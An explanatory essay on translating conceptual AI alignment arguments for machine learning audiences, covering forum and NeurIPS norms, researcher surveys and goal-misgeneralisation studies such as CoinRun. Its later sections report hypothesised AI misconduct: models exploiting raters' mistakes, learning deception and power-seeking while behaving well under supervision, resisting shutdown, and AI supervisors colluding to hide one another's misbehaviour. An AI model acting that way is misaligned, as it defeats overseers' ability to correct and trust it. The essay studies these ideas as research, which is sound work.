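# Making conceptual AI alignment work legible to machine learning researchers and funders

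## What conceptual alignment work is, and what machine learning expects of a paper

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the early interest came from people who worried that a very capable future system with the wrong goal would do irreversible harm. Some alignment researchers now train models and measure their behaviour, and some examine the internals of neural networks. Others reason about what capable systems would do and why, try to define words such as "goal" precisely, or prove theorems about idealised agents. Conceptual alignment work is work of this last kind, which relies mainly on argument, definition or mathematics rather than experiment.

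For example, developers usually cannot measure what they want from a system, so they train it on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. Suppose they want an assistant that tells the truth, and they reward it whenever human raters approve of an answer. At least two goals would earn a high score: telling the truth, and saying whatever raters will approve of. Both goals lead to the same answers as long as the raters can recognise a true answer. When users later ask questions whose answers nobody can check, the two goals lead to different answers, and the system may turn out to have the goal that nobody intended.

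The middle step can be stated formally. Let S be the set of situations that occur in training, and suppose that goals g₁ and g₂ recommend the same action in every situation in S. Then a system acting on g₁ earns the same training score as a system acting on g₂, whatever rule turns actions into scores. Scores can therefore distinguish the two systems only in situations outside S.

The argument shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. A critic can reply that training a neural network tends to produce some solutions rather than others even when their scores are equal, and that the solution it produces may well be harmless. A critic can also ask what it means for a large network to have a goal at all. Machine learning papers usually call the outcome goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended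 one.

### How the forums work

Arguments like this one mostly reached other researchers through two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum opened in beta on 10 July 2018 and launched officially on 29 October 2018, replacing the smaller Agent Foundations Forum, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a neighbouring discussion site.

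The LessWrong team, which founded the forum, wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that journals or conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking to each other. They thought a well-designed forum now had better prospects because it offered immediate publication, links that anyone could share, and a distributed rating of quality, which they equated with peer review. They also called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on methods or standards, and hoped that good standards would grow out of the discussion.

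Anyone can post on LessWrong, and posts appear immediately. Readers comment and vote on them, and the votes add up to a reputation score called karma. The Alignment Forum is stricter. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members who could post there directly and promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. Everyone else's submissions went into a queue, where they were due a decision within three days and, if refused, at least one sentence of explanation. While they waited, they were open for discussion on LessWrong. The standard for suitable content was loose, covering anything a researcher would bring up with a colleague in the lab. The LessWrong team reported that several hundred people had by then contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments.

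The distributed rating is a doubtful substitute for peer review. In *An Alignment Journal*, the founders of a new peer-reviewed journal for the field grant that online distribution is extremely fast and that a few pieces attract deep scrutiny. But they say feedback is very uneven, and all but the most popular work often gets no deep review by an expert. They attribute this partly to universities, which regard such reviewing as informal and give experts no credit for it. The founders are making the case for their own journal, but their complaint is consistent with how the rating works, since votes and comments go to work that already has readers' attention.

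Forum posts also don't form an archival record in the academic sense. The LessWrong team hoped the Forum would become the field's archive and library, and old posts remain online and searchable. But an author can edit a post after others have cited it, and the indexes academics use to find and count publications mostly omit forum posts. In *An Alignment Journal*, the journal's founders promise citations, archival records and stable indexing under the heading of legibility.

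Vocabulary is a further barrier, because forum writers have built up terms that they use among themselves without explanation. "Inner alignment" is the match between the goal a system has learned and the objective its developers trained it on. A "mesa-optimizer" is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. "Corrigibility" is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, recalls in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* that even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language used to be hard to get across to machine learning researchers. In their framework, people specified an agent's goals with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and there was no place for instructions. Language models have since made instructions commonplace. Newcomers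 who want to learn the vocabulary have trouble too. One commenter on *Welcome & FAQ!* had started its reading list in late 2021 with the first item, a series called *Embedded Agency*, and found it a confusing introduction to alignment.

### How a machine learning conference works

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at large annual conferences, the best known of which is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. NeurIPS has a rigid calendar. In 2026, the deadline for full papers is 6 May, the decision date is 24 September, and the conference is in December.

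The form is also rigid. NeurIPS (2026) limits main-track papers to nine pages of main text in a fixed template, with proofs and further detail in appendices that reviewers need not read. Review is double-blind, so reviewers are anonymous and are not supposed to know who the authors are. Authors may still post a preprint under their own names on a repository such as arXiv, which has its own rules about what it accepts. After the first reviews, authors can answer each one in up to 10,000 characters, but they cannot revise the paper. An open discussion follows, and then the reviewers and the area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, continue privately.

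NeurIPS permanently archives accepted papers and publishes their reviews alongside them. Authors may not submit the same work to another archival venue while NeurIPS is reviewing it, but they may submit it to workshops that keep no archive.

Reviewers and area chairs have little time for each paper. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, up from 9,467 in 2020, and 20,518 reviewers. Each paper needs several reviews, so each reviewer has to handle several papers. The 1,663 area chairs had about thirteen submissions each on average. The conference accepted 5,290 papers, or 24.52%. The program chairs had recruited more first-time area chairs than before, and they warned that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming, as alignment theory's is.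 They also reported that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. Under these conditions, an unfamiliar argument that takes an afternoon to absorb does badly, even if it is sound.

What counts as a contribution? Reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality, and under quality NeurIPS (2026) has them ask whether theoretical analysis or experimental results support the claims. In practice the support is usually an experiment, a result on a benchmark (a standard test on which researchers compare methods) or a theorem. Since 2026 authors have also had to declare a contribution type, and the type changes how reviewers apply the criteria:

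| Contribution type | Main contribution | An example NeurIPS gives |
|---|---|---|
| General | None of the special cases below | A new model for segmenting images, with its training data |
| Theory | Analysis and proofs | The neural tangent kernel, a formal link between neural networks and an older family of methods |
| Use-inspired | An approach fitted to a real application | Estimating the height of forest canopies |
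| Concept and feasibility | A highly novel idea too large to validate in one paper | Capsule networks, a new architecture tried on images of digits |
| Negative results | Understanding of a surprising failure or impossibility | A proof that several criteria of fairness cannot all hold at once |

The examples come from a NeurIPS (2026) post explaining the types to authors. Several of these types suit conceptual work better than the field's reputation for demanding experiments suggests. A theory paper needs no experiments, and NeurIPS tells reviewers to give credit for a new mathematical definition that gives the community vocabulary. The fairness result is also encouraging, because it turned a dispute over what "fair" should mean into a theorem. For concept and feasibility papers, the guidelines list conceptual arguments as acceptable support. However, both of NeurIPS's model papers for that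 type contain experiments, and the stated bar for significance and originality is high.

The rater argument, as it stands, contains one almost trivial proof and no data, so it would probably fail as a main-track paper under any of the five types. It fits better in NeurIPS's separate track for position papers, which argue for a view and have their own review form. One example paper for that track argues that ordinary probability theory suffices for causal inference. NeurIPS classes it as a position paper because it takes a conceptual stance and proposes no new algorithm.

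### What "legible" means

Outside a few online communities, "legible" mostly describes handwriting. Applied to research, it means that a given audience can understand a text and can check it by that audience's own standards. A text is therefore always legible to somebody in particular. A post full of "mesa-optimizers" may be perfectly legible to regular readers of the Alignment Forum and opaque to a specialist in computer vision. (Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on the forums, applies the word to safety problems and not to texts.)

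Complaints that a piece of work is illegible conflate three properties: whether the text is easy to read, whether readers can check it, and whether they can recognise it as a contribution. To recognise it as a contribution, readers must see what sort of result it offers and which standard applies to it. A text can have any one of the three properties without the other two.

The claim "Training will probably give advanced AI systems goals that nobody chose" is easy to understand, but nobody can check it in that form because it doesn't specify a kind of system or a test for what the system's goal is. A machine learning reviewer would find no method, measurement or theorem in it.

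A fully formal proof that a straight line cannot separate two classes of data whose true boundary is curved could fill forty pages with symbols written for a computer to verify. A program could check every line, but hardly anyone could read it with ease. The proof would not count as a contribution either, because readers already know the result. NeurIPS uses this result as its example of a claim that is rigorous and important but not original.

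The opposite case is a paper that reports a record score on a well-known benchmark but is full of acronyms, and whose code requires specialised hardware and software that is not freely available. Any reviewer will immediately recognise what kind of contribution it is, but few could read it comfortably and fewer could rerun the code. NeurIPS prefers code that others can run, but it accepts both the hardware and the software requirements as reasons for submitting code that others cannot run.

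The NeurIPS criteria don't clearly separate the first two properties. NeurIPS counts good organisation as part of clarity, but it also describes a superbly written paper as one that provides "enough information for an expert reader to reproduce its results".

Ease of reading, at any rate, is not what gets a paper accepted. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, applied readability formulas to the titles and abstracts of 24,772 NeurIPS papers published from 1987 to 2024, with millions of papers from arXiv and from the biomedical database PubMed for comparison. Their main measure was Flesch Reading Ease, on which a higher score means easier text:

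score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The average readability score of NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to about 13 in 2024. The two researchers describe a score of 25 as very difficult and 10 as demanding doctoral-level reading. Scores for arXiv abstracts from outside machine learning fell more slowly. Acronyms in NeurIPS titles rose from 0.33 to 3.21 per hundred words. About 89% of the acronyms in NeurIPS abstracts appeared fewer than ten times in the whole collection, compared with 79% across the sciences, so most never became shared vocabulary. Machine learning researchers coin private terms much as forum writers do.

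These figures need some caution because the formula measures only word and sentence length. It penalises "reinforcement learning", which every NeurIPS reader knows, as heavily as an obscure phrase with the same number of syllables. When Rangarajan and Krishnan had six language models rate the same abstracts, the ratings stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then improved, contradicting the formulas. NeurIPS abstracts still contain fewer acronyms than biomedical ones. The study does not cover full texts, and it is a position paper arguing that NeurIPS should adopt writing standards. Its evidence that clearly written papers are cited more is thin. The most cited tenth of papers scored 20.8 on average and the least cited tenth 18.7, a small gap that may have other causes.

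Still, every abstract in the NeurIPS sample comes from an accepted paper. A forum author who only simplifies the prose has probably not dealt with the main obstacle, which is that reviewers cannot tell what they are supposed to check. NeurIPS has begun to treat ease of reading as a separate task. NeurIPS (2026) asks authors for a plain-language summary of each accepted paper, in at most 150 words, for journalists, policymakers and other outsiders.

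### Four audiences

Conceptual work has to be legible to four groups of people, and they check different things.

Machine learning researchers will want a demonstration of the rater argument in a trained system, or a theorem whose assumptions roughly hold in real training. They will ask how often the unintended goal appears and what makes it more likely.

Academics in other fields judge the work by different standards. An economist will recognise a problem similar to a familiar one, in which an employee's bonus depends on the one part of the job that the firm can measure, and will want to know what the AI case adds. A philosopher will ask hard questions about what it takes to have a goal. These readers matter a good deal if most of the key questions in alignment are philosophical, as one commenter on *An Alignment Journal* maintained. The commenter conceded that the journal's reviewers would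 find very speculative philosophy especially hard to judge.

Funders have to decide before the work exists, often on topics outside their expertise. They can examine only the applicant's earlier work, the plan, and the opinions of people they trust.

Employers use research papers as evidence of what a person can do. A long comment thread in which an idea took shape may be better evidence of ability than a conference paper with nine authors, but somebody at the hiring organisation has to know the subject well enough to read it. Counting publications is quicker, but workshop papers do not help much because, as *An Alignment Journal* notes, workshops provide no formal publications for career progression.

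## What machine learning researchers know and what persuades them

Before rewriting an alignment argument for machine learning researchers, an author needs to know what they have already heard and what they tend to object to. Vael Gates, who has studied researchers' attitudes to AI risk, produced two of the main sources of evidence in 2022, a small rating study with Collin Burns and 97 long interviews. Severin Field's 2025 survey added figures on vocabulary.

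### Eight texts and 28 readers

Gates and Burns chose authors at random from three leading 2021 machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 28 of them went through the same eight introductions to AI risk and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it, and how informative it was. Gates and Burns summarised the results as rough orderings, with ties (marked "=") where scores were close.

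| Text | Author's background | Liked | Agreed | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More is Different for AI* (opening posts) | Machine learning professor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (talk) | Gates, not an AI researcher | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* | Professor of natural language processing | 3= | 2= | 3 |
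| *Frequent arguments about alignment* | Machine learning researcher at a company | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| *Of Myths and Moonshine* | AI professor | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | Alignment researcher | 6= | not ranked | 4= |
| *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | Analyst at a grant-making foundation | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | Philosopher at the same foundation | 8 | 6= | 8 |

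The winning series argues that machine learning systems behave in qualitatively new ways as they grow. The last-ranked talk argues that advanced systems would seek power and might permanently disempower humanity. In written comments, readers asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear, and wanted authors to be "realistic" and not "speculative". Gates and Burns noted that the three lowest-ranked items were popular among people already worried about AI, so their favourites are a poor guide to what a machine learning audience will like.

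Readers liked and agreed with *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* less than *Of Myths and Moonshine*, but found the two about equally informative. An author who only asks colleagues whether they liked a draft won't find out whether they agreed with it or learned anything from it.

The study's main weakness is that its ratings did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Commenters pointed out that the winning series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so readers may have preferred it because it gave them less to dispute. One commenter suggested swapping the authors' names to see how much of the effect came from prestige. Gates's own talk was among the eight texts, and the participants probably knew who was running the survey. They also saw the texts in a fixed order, which could have affected their view of the later ones.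 Gates and Burns favoured short pieces, so they did not test *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a longer paper written for this audience.

### What 97 researchers accepted and rejected

Gates interviewed 97 people in February and March 2022, selecting 92 from NeurIPS and ICML submissions and finding the other five through recommendations. Most worked at universities, and 38 were doctoral students. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

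Gates put two arguments to them. The first, the alignment argument, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second, about instrumental incentives, was that such systems will have an incentive to prevent people from switching them off or limiting them, because doing so helps with almost any goal, and that this is also dangerous.

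Fifty-five people called the alignment argument valid at some point in the conversation, and 55 said the same of the incentives argument. Another 40 never accepted the alignment argument, and 36 never accepted the incentives argument. This method is generous because it counts anyone who once called an argument valid as accepting it, however many objections they raised. Fifty-eight people objected to the alignment argument, so 18 of them must have both accepted and rejected it.

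Some people who rejected the alignment argument expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or to catch failures in testing before release. Others thought that nobody would write an objective with such consequences, that perfect alignment is unnecessary, or that humans are badly aligned with one another too. The most common replies to the argument about incentives were that designers would choose a different objective and that humans or other AI systems would supervise the system. Seventeen people considered misuse a bigger problem than either alignment or incentives.

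None of these replies depends on forum vocabulary, and people didn't need that vocabulary to accept the alignment argument. Of the 55 who accepted it, 30 had never heard of AI alignment, so an author can evidently get the argument across without naming the field.

People who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, accepted both arguments more often. Acceptance also seemed to vary by research area. About 57% of the 19 computer vision researchers rejected the alignment argument, compared with 30% of the 19 in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by pursuing rewards. Reinforcement learning researchers may have rejected it less often because they had seen a reward go wrong in their own experiments. But these groups are small, and another way of assigning people to areas gave somewhat different figures.

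Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees and got 82 replies. Of those who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said they had done something new in their work because of it. That is a good result for one conversation, but Gates did not ask which way their beliefs had changed. Those who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely than the others to report a lasting effect (45% did). People were also reporting effects on themselves to the person who had interviewed them, and there was no comparison group.

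Puzzlingly, none of the 13 interviewees who had expressed some interest in alignment research were among the 12 who later reported taking a new action. Almost all of the 13 had said they would need more knowledge, a more specific research question, or some incentive. Researchers who weren't interested often had other priorities, and some wanted to see examples of the risks in current systems.

The interview data have other weaknesses. When people had rejected the earlier arguments, Gates tended to skip the question about working on alignment, to spare them frustration. One person did most of the coding of the transcripts, knowing whose answers they were, and nobody systematically checked the coding.

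### Familiarity and concern

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured knowledge of alignment terms more directly. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and got 111 responses. Two thirds were from academics, about 16% from people in industry and about 9% from AI safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with four alignment concepts and four machine learning concepts, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

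| Concept | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | Different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation | 63% | 21% |
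| Coherent extrapolated volition | Aiming at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

(The abstract gives 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

People may know an idea without recognising the term for it. In the same sample, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for fitting a model by reducing its average error on training data. Many of them presumably do this every week. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although 63% barely knew the term for that idea. A draft should explain the idea first and mention the term afterwards, if at all.

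Field also asked respondents whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. The answers tended to fall into two clusters, with some people seeing future AI as a controllable tool and others seeing it as an agent that might escape control. The previous section's argument about an assistant trained on raters' approval assumes that a system can have a goal. About 37% of Field's respondents agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own, so they would reject the argument at that step even if it were clearly written.

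People who knew the alignment terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The data are too weak to show that reading about alignment persuades people. Field calls the relationship strong, but the largest correlation he reports between familiarity and these beliefs is −0.30, between knowing instrumental convergence and believing in the off switch. That means familiarity is associated with about 9% of the variation in that belief. The most direct measure of concern was whether respondents agreed that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. About 77% agreed, and the correlation between agreement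 and familiarity never exceeded 0.09.

Cause may also run the other way, since people who are already worried go looking for the literature. A third factor could produce both, and the survey contains an obvious candidate. Most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship in which Field was taking part, and safety researchers know the terms and hold the concerns as part of their job. Suppose that familiarity and belief were unrelated within each group, and that only the difference between safety researchers and everyone else linked them. The correlation across the whole sample would then be

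r = p(1 − p) × Δx × Δy / (σx × σy)

where p is the share of safety researchers, Δx and Δy are the gaps between the two groups in average familiarity and average belief, and σx and σy are the standard deviations across the sample. For the off-switch statement, Field's figures give p ≈ 0.09, Δy ≈ −1.6 and σy ≈ 1.3. If safety researchers scored two points higher on familiarity, with a standard deviation of 1.3 (both guesses), r comes to about −0.15. Roughly ten people could therefore account for half of the correlation without any reading having changed anyone's mind.

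Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings and asked how much they agreed with the statements before and after reading it. Three of the readings warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that avoided the subject of catastrophe. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The result doesn't support the idea that a short text is enough to persuade people, but only 87 respondents got past this stage, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

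### What may have changed

Gates's interviews took place before ChatGPT, when some researchers hadn't noticed how much language models had improved. Later surveys used different samples and questions, so they can suggest which of the interview findings are out of date but cannot measure a trend.

Researchers now seem less likely to dismiss AGI. In the interviews, 22% thought humanity would never build it. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews. Only 3.9% called AGI impossible, and 22.3% thought it already existed. An author can probably skip arguing that such systems are conceivable. However, 52.4% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. An argument that also applies to systems already in use avoids the dispute over whether one is needed.

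Estimates of the danger have risen too. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. That round had 1,580 usable responses and a response rate of about 10%. AI Impacts collected the data in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026.

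*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a larger survey from the same year, analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Asked for the one thing that most worried them about AI, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control, and 10.6% malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for demanding probabilities, which they say hides uncertainty and disagreement among researchers. The low figure for existential risk is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fraud and propaganda, which are already happening. The typical reader probably takes the risk somewhat seriously but thinks about other things first.

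Even the familiar worries are vague. Karanam, who did most of the coding for that survey, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people worried about misuse described a specific case. These researchers can also leave their central terms undefined, as alignment authors do.

The 2022 finding that 41% had heard of alignment is probably out of date as well, since two thirds of Field's sample knew at least a little about the alignment problem. None of the later results covers the specialised terms, so it is safest to assume readers still don't know them. Examples have become easier to find. Gates had to ask people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, and many replied that nobody would design the objective that way. An author can now start from a chatbot trained in a common way, on human ratings.

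Researchers still seem to want evidence. One of Field's respondents complained that one reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

### Testing a draft on five readers

Surveys describe the average reader, and a draft can fail for reasons of its own. A cheap test is to give it to five machine learning researchers who don't read the forums and who work in different areas. The author's name should be left off if possible, and the author should explain nothing beforehand. Each reader then answers five questions in writing, the first without looking back at the text:

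1. What does the draft claim? Answer in one or two sentences.
2. Describe one system to which the claim applies and one to which it doesn't.
3. What experiment or proof would show that the claim is wrong?
4. Which step is the weakest, and why?
5. How far do you agree, from 1 to 7, and did you already think so before reading?

The order matters, because a reader who has just declared disagreement may restate the claim in a form that is easier to reject. The first three answers test understanding. The last two are informative only if those three are roughly right. For the argument about raters, typical comments would sort like this:

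| Comment | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The AI will become conscious and turn on us. | Not understood. The argument involves neither consciousness nor hostility. |
| The model will simply get worse on unfamiliar questions. | Not understood. The claim is that it stays competent and pursues another goal. |
| Hire better raters. | Probably not understood. Ask what happens on questions that no rater can check. |
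| Both goals fit the training data, but training favours honesty because it is simpler. | Understood and rejected. The reader accepts the tie in scores and disputes what follows. |
| A neural network doesn't have goals. | Understood and rejected, if the reader can also say where the argument needs one. |
| This is too speculative. | Unclear. Ask which step lacks evidence. |

Five readers are enough to expose common misreadings. If 30% of the intended audience would misunderstand a passage, the chance that at least one of five readers does so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. For a misreading that affects 10%, the chance is only 41%. A sample of five is also too small to estimate what share of the field will agree.

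A writer can fix a misunderstanding by rewriting the passage that caused it, but a reasoned rejection needs an answer, new evidence or a weaker claim. Deleting the disputed step would probably raise the ratings, but readers would then be approving a different argument.

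## Restating a claim in machine learning terms, and checking what was lost

Restating an argument in another field's vocabulary can change it as much as deleting a disputed step, but the author is less likely to notice because each new word looks like a small improvement in style. The author therefore needs a way to restate the claim so that machine learning researchers can check it, and then a way to find out whether it is still the claim that mattered.

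### Five steps

A forum post can follow a dozen connected ideas. A machine learning paper has room for perhaps one to three specific claims, each with its evidence, and the rest of the text supports them or explains why they matter. To get one such claim out of a post:

1. Isolate it. Split the argument wherever a "so" or a "because" joins two statements, and pick one of the pieces.
2. Replace each private term with a standard one, or define it. If the standard term fits only roughly, write down the difference.
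3. Describe what researchers would observe if the claim were false.
4. State the scope: which systems, trained how, in which situations. State the strength as well. One clear example proves that something can happen but gives little idea of how often it does.
5. Cite the nearest existing work and explain what the new claim adds.

Suppose a post contains the sentence "RLHF will give you a mesa-optimizer that wants approval and plays along until it can defect." RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. The sentence makes at least three claims: the model searches internally for ways to reach a goal, the goal is approval, and the model behaves well for strategic reasons. If the author picks the second, which is the argument about raters from the first section, a restatement might read:

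> If we fine-tune a language model on human ratings, using only questions on which the raters judged the answers accurately, the model will endorse false beliefs that most raters hold about other questions more often than it did before fine-tuning.

The claim covers language models that are trained on ratings and answer factual questions. It is false if endorsement stays level or falls. A careful author would also include questions on which raters have no opinion, because a model that gets worse on those too may have lost ability in general.

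The nearest existing work is on sycophancy, a model's tendency to match its answers to a person's stated views whether or not they are true. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) cites two studies that found it in models trained with RLHF. Those findings don't settle the restated claim, because the raters in ordinary training may have rewarded flattering answers directly, in which case the fault would lie in the ratings. The restatement therefore includes only questions that raters judged correctly.

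Real cases are hard to sort in this way. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) discuss InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Its developers had trained it to be harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The paper lists this only as a possible example of a misgeneralised goal. OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such answers during training.

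The restated claim about raters doesn't mention search or strategy. If strategy was the alarming part of the post, the author still has to translate it.

### One argument on a forum and at a conference

Ngo posted a version of his argument to the forums in August 2022, then revised it with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann. The ICLR conference published it in 2024, after a chair had vetoed an earlier submission as too speculative. Ngo had already written the forum version for people familiar with machine learning, so comparing the two versions shows only the last part of turning forum writing into a conference paper.

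Both versions assume that developers build AGI roughly as they build today's language models, by training a large network to predict data and then applying RLHF. Such a system would learn facts about its own situation and exploit its raters' mistakes. It would acquire goals that extend beyond its training tasks and seek power to achieve them, while behaving well as long as people were in control.

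| | Forum, August 2022 | ICLR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Without substantial preventive action, AGIs will likely pursue very undesirable goals | AGIs trained like today's best models could learn deception, misaligned goals and power-seeking |
| Structure | Three successive phases of training | Three properties, with a diagram of what contributes to each |
| Headings | Mostly predictions in full sentences | Mostly topics, such as "Power-seeking strategies" |
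| Evidence that models know about themselves | GPT-3's replies to a few prompts | GPT-4's scores on two tests, and published studies |
| How AGIs might take control | Main text | Mostly an appendix |
| Governance | No known proposal is plausible | Ways of certifying training runs would make cooperation more viable |

The change from "will likely" to "could" is only partial. Ngo and colleagues still argue in the introduction that AGIs trained with RLHF will likely learn to plan towards misaligned goals, and in the main text they call the prospect of deploying power-seeking AGIs "an unacceptable risk". The hedging is heaviest in the conference abstract, which describes the systems as "hypothetical" and the text as a position paper, so someone who reads only that abstract will underestimate how much the paper claims. The abstract of a preprint with the same title (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022)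 is blunter and raises the possibility that misaligned AGIs would irreversibly undermine human control over the world.

The vocabulary moved in two directions. Some of the new terms are standard ones with literature behind them, such as "spurious correlations" for features that happen to accompany reward in training. In other places the three researchers coined terms and defined them. The forum version had contrasted policies that follow heuristics with policies that pursue goals. (A policy is the rule, here a neural network, by which a system chooses its actions.) In the conference paper, a policy plans towards "internally-represented goals" if it meets three conditions:

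- It represents high-level outcomes that it could influence.
- It represents predictions about which actions lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about some favoured set of outcomes.

An endnote adds that a stricter definition would come closer to "mesa-optimizer" but would be hard to specify precisely. The preprint shortens the definition to one sentence and then works through the example of PlaNet, an existing system that simulates sequences of actions and scores them with a learned reward model. Pointing to a real system that could meet a definition is a good way to show a sceptical reader that the definition has content.

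The new evidence concerns situational awareness, a model's ability to identify and use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. Ngo and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 questions about its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly without any examples. They also showed it news articles and asked whether each could have been in its pretraining data, and it was right every time.

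These tests fall well short of showing that future models will notice without prompting whether they are in training or in use, and will behave differently as a result. In both tests the researchers asked the model directly. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that the second test covered only texts incompatible with pretraining. The results make one premise more believable, but not the premises about goals and power.

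The forum version defended its vague central concept by comparing it with "energy" in seventeenth-century physics, which was also vague at first. The conference paper replaces that comparison with a note on "pre-formal conjectures", which argues that informal analysis is necessary because nobody can verify how present networks work, new abilities can appear with little warning, and progress is fast. A machine learning reviewer can at least dispute each of those three claims.

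The main text omitted the forum version's argument that people would come to rely on AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and that this would fail because the systems would agree to stay silent about one another's misbehaviour. This was perhaps the hardest step to support from the literature of the time, but it was also a main reason to expect the most popular remedy to fail. The rest of the argument remained recognisable, though it was stated less confidently and its early steps had more support.

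### From inner misalignment to goal misgeneralisation

The second case changed more. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms "mesa-optimizer" and "inner alignment". The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search. The paper defines inner alignment only for networks that search, as a match between the objective used in the search and the one on which developers trained the network.

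Their simplest example is an agent that learns to reach doors in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021; presented at ICML 2022) demonstrates this kind of failure in trained agents. Its best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

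The agents had kept their skill at the game, so they had not simply broken down. To test whether they were trying to move right or to reach the wall where the coin used to be, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The researchers also examined the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides the learning of the part that acts. It gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. So the part that acts had learned moving right as a stand-in for the coin, while the critic had learned the wall.

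Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Agents trained without any such levels missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that could not see it would have. This does not necessarily mean they had learned to pursue the coin. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, reports a difference of 3.63% and considers it plausible that the agent had merely learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

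Langosco and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces. They compare two explanations of it:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function R, averaged over many possible R with prior weights η(R). Similarly, p_dev(τ) is the probability of τ if it came from a "device", a fixed policy d with no aim, averaged over possible d in the same way. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the changed environment is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average.

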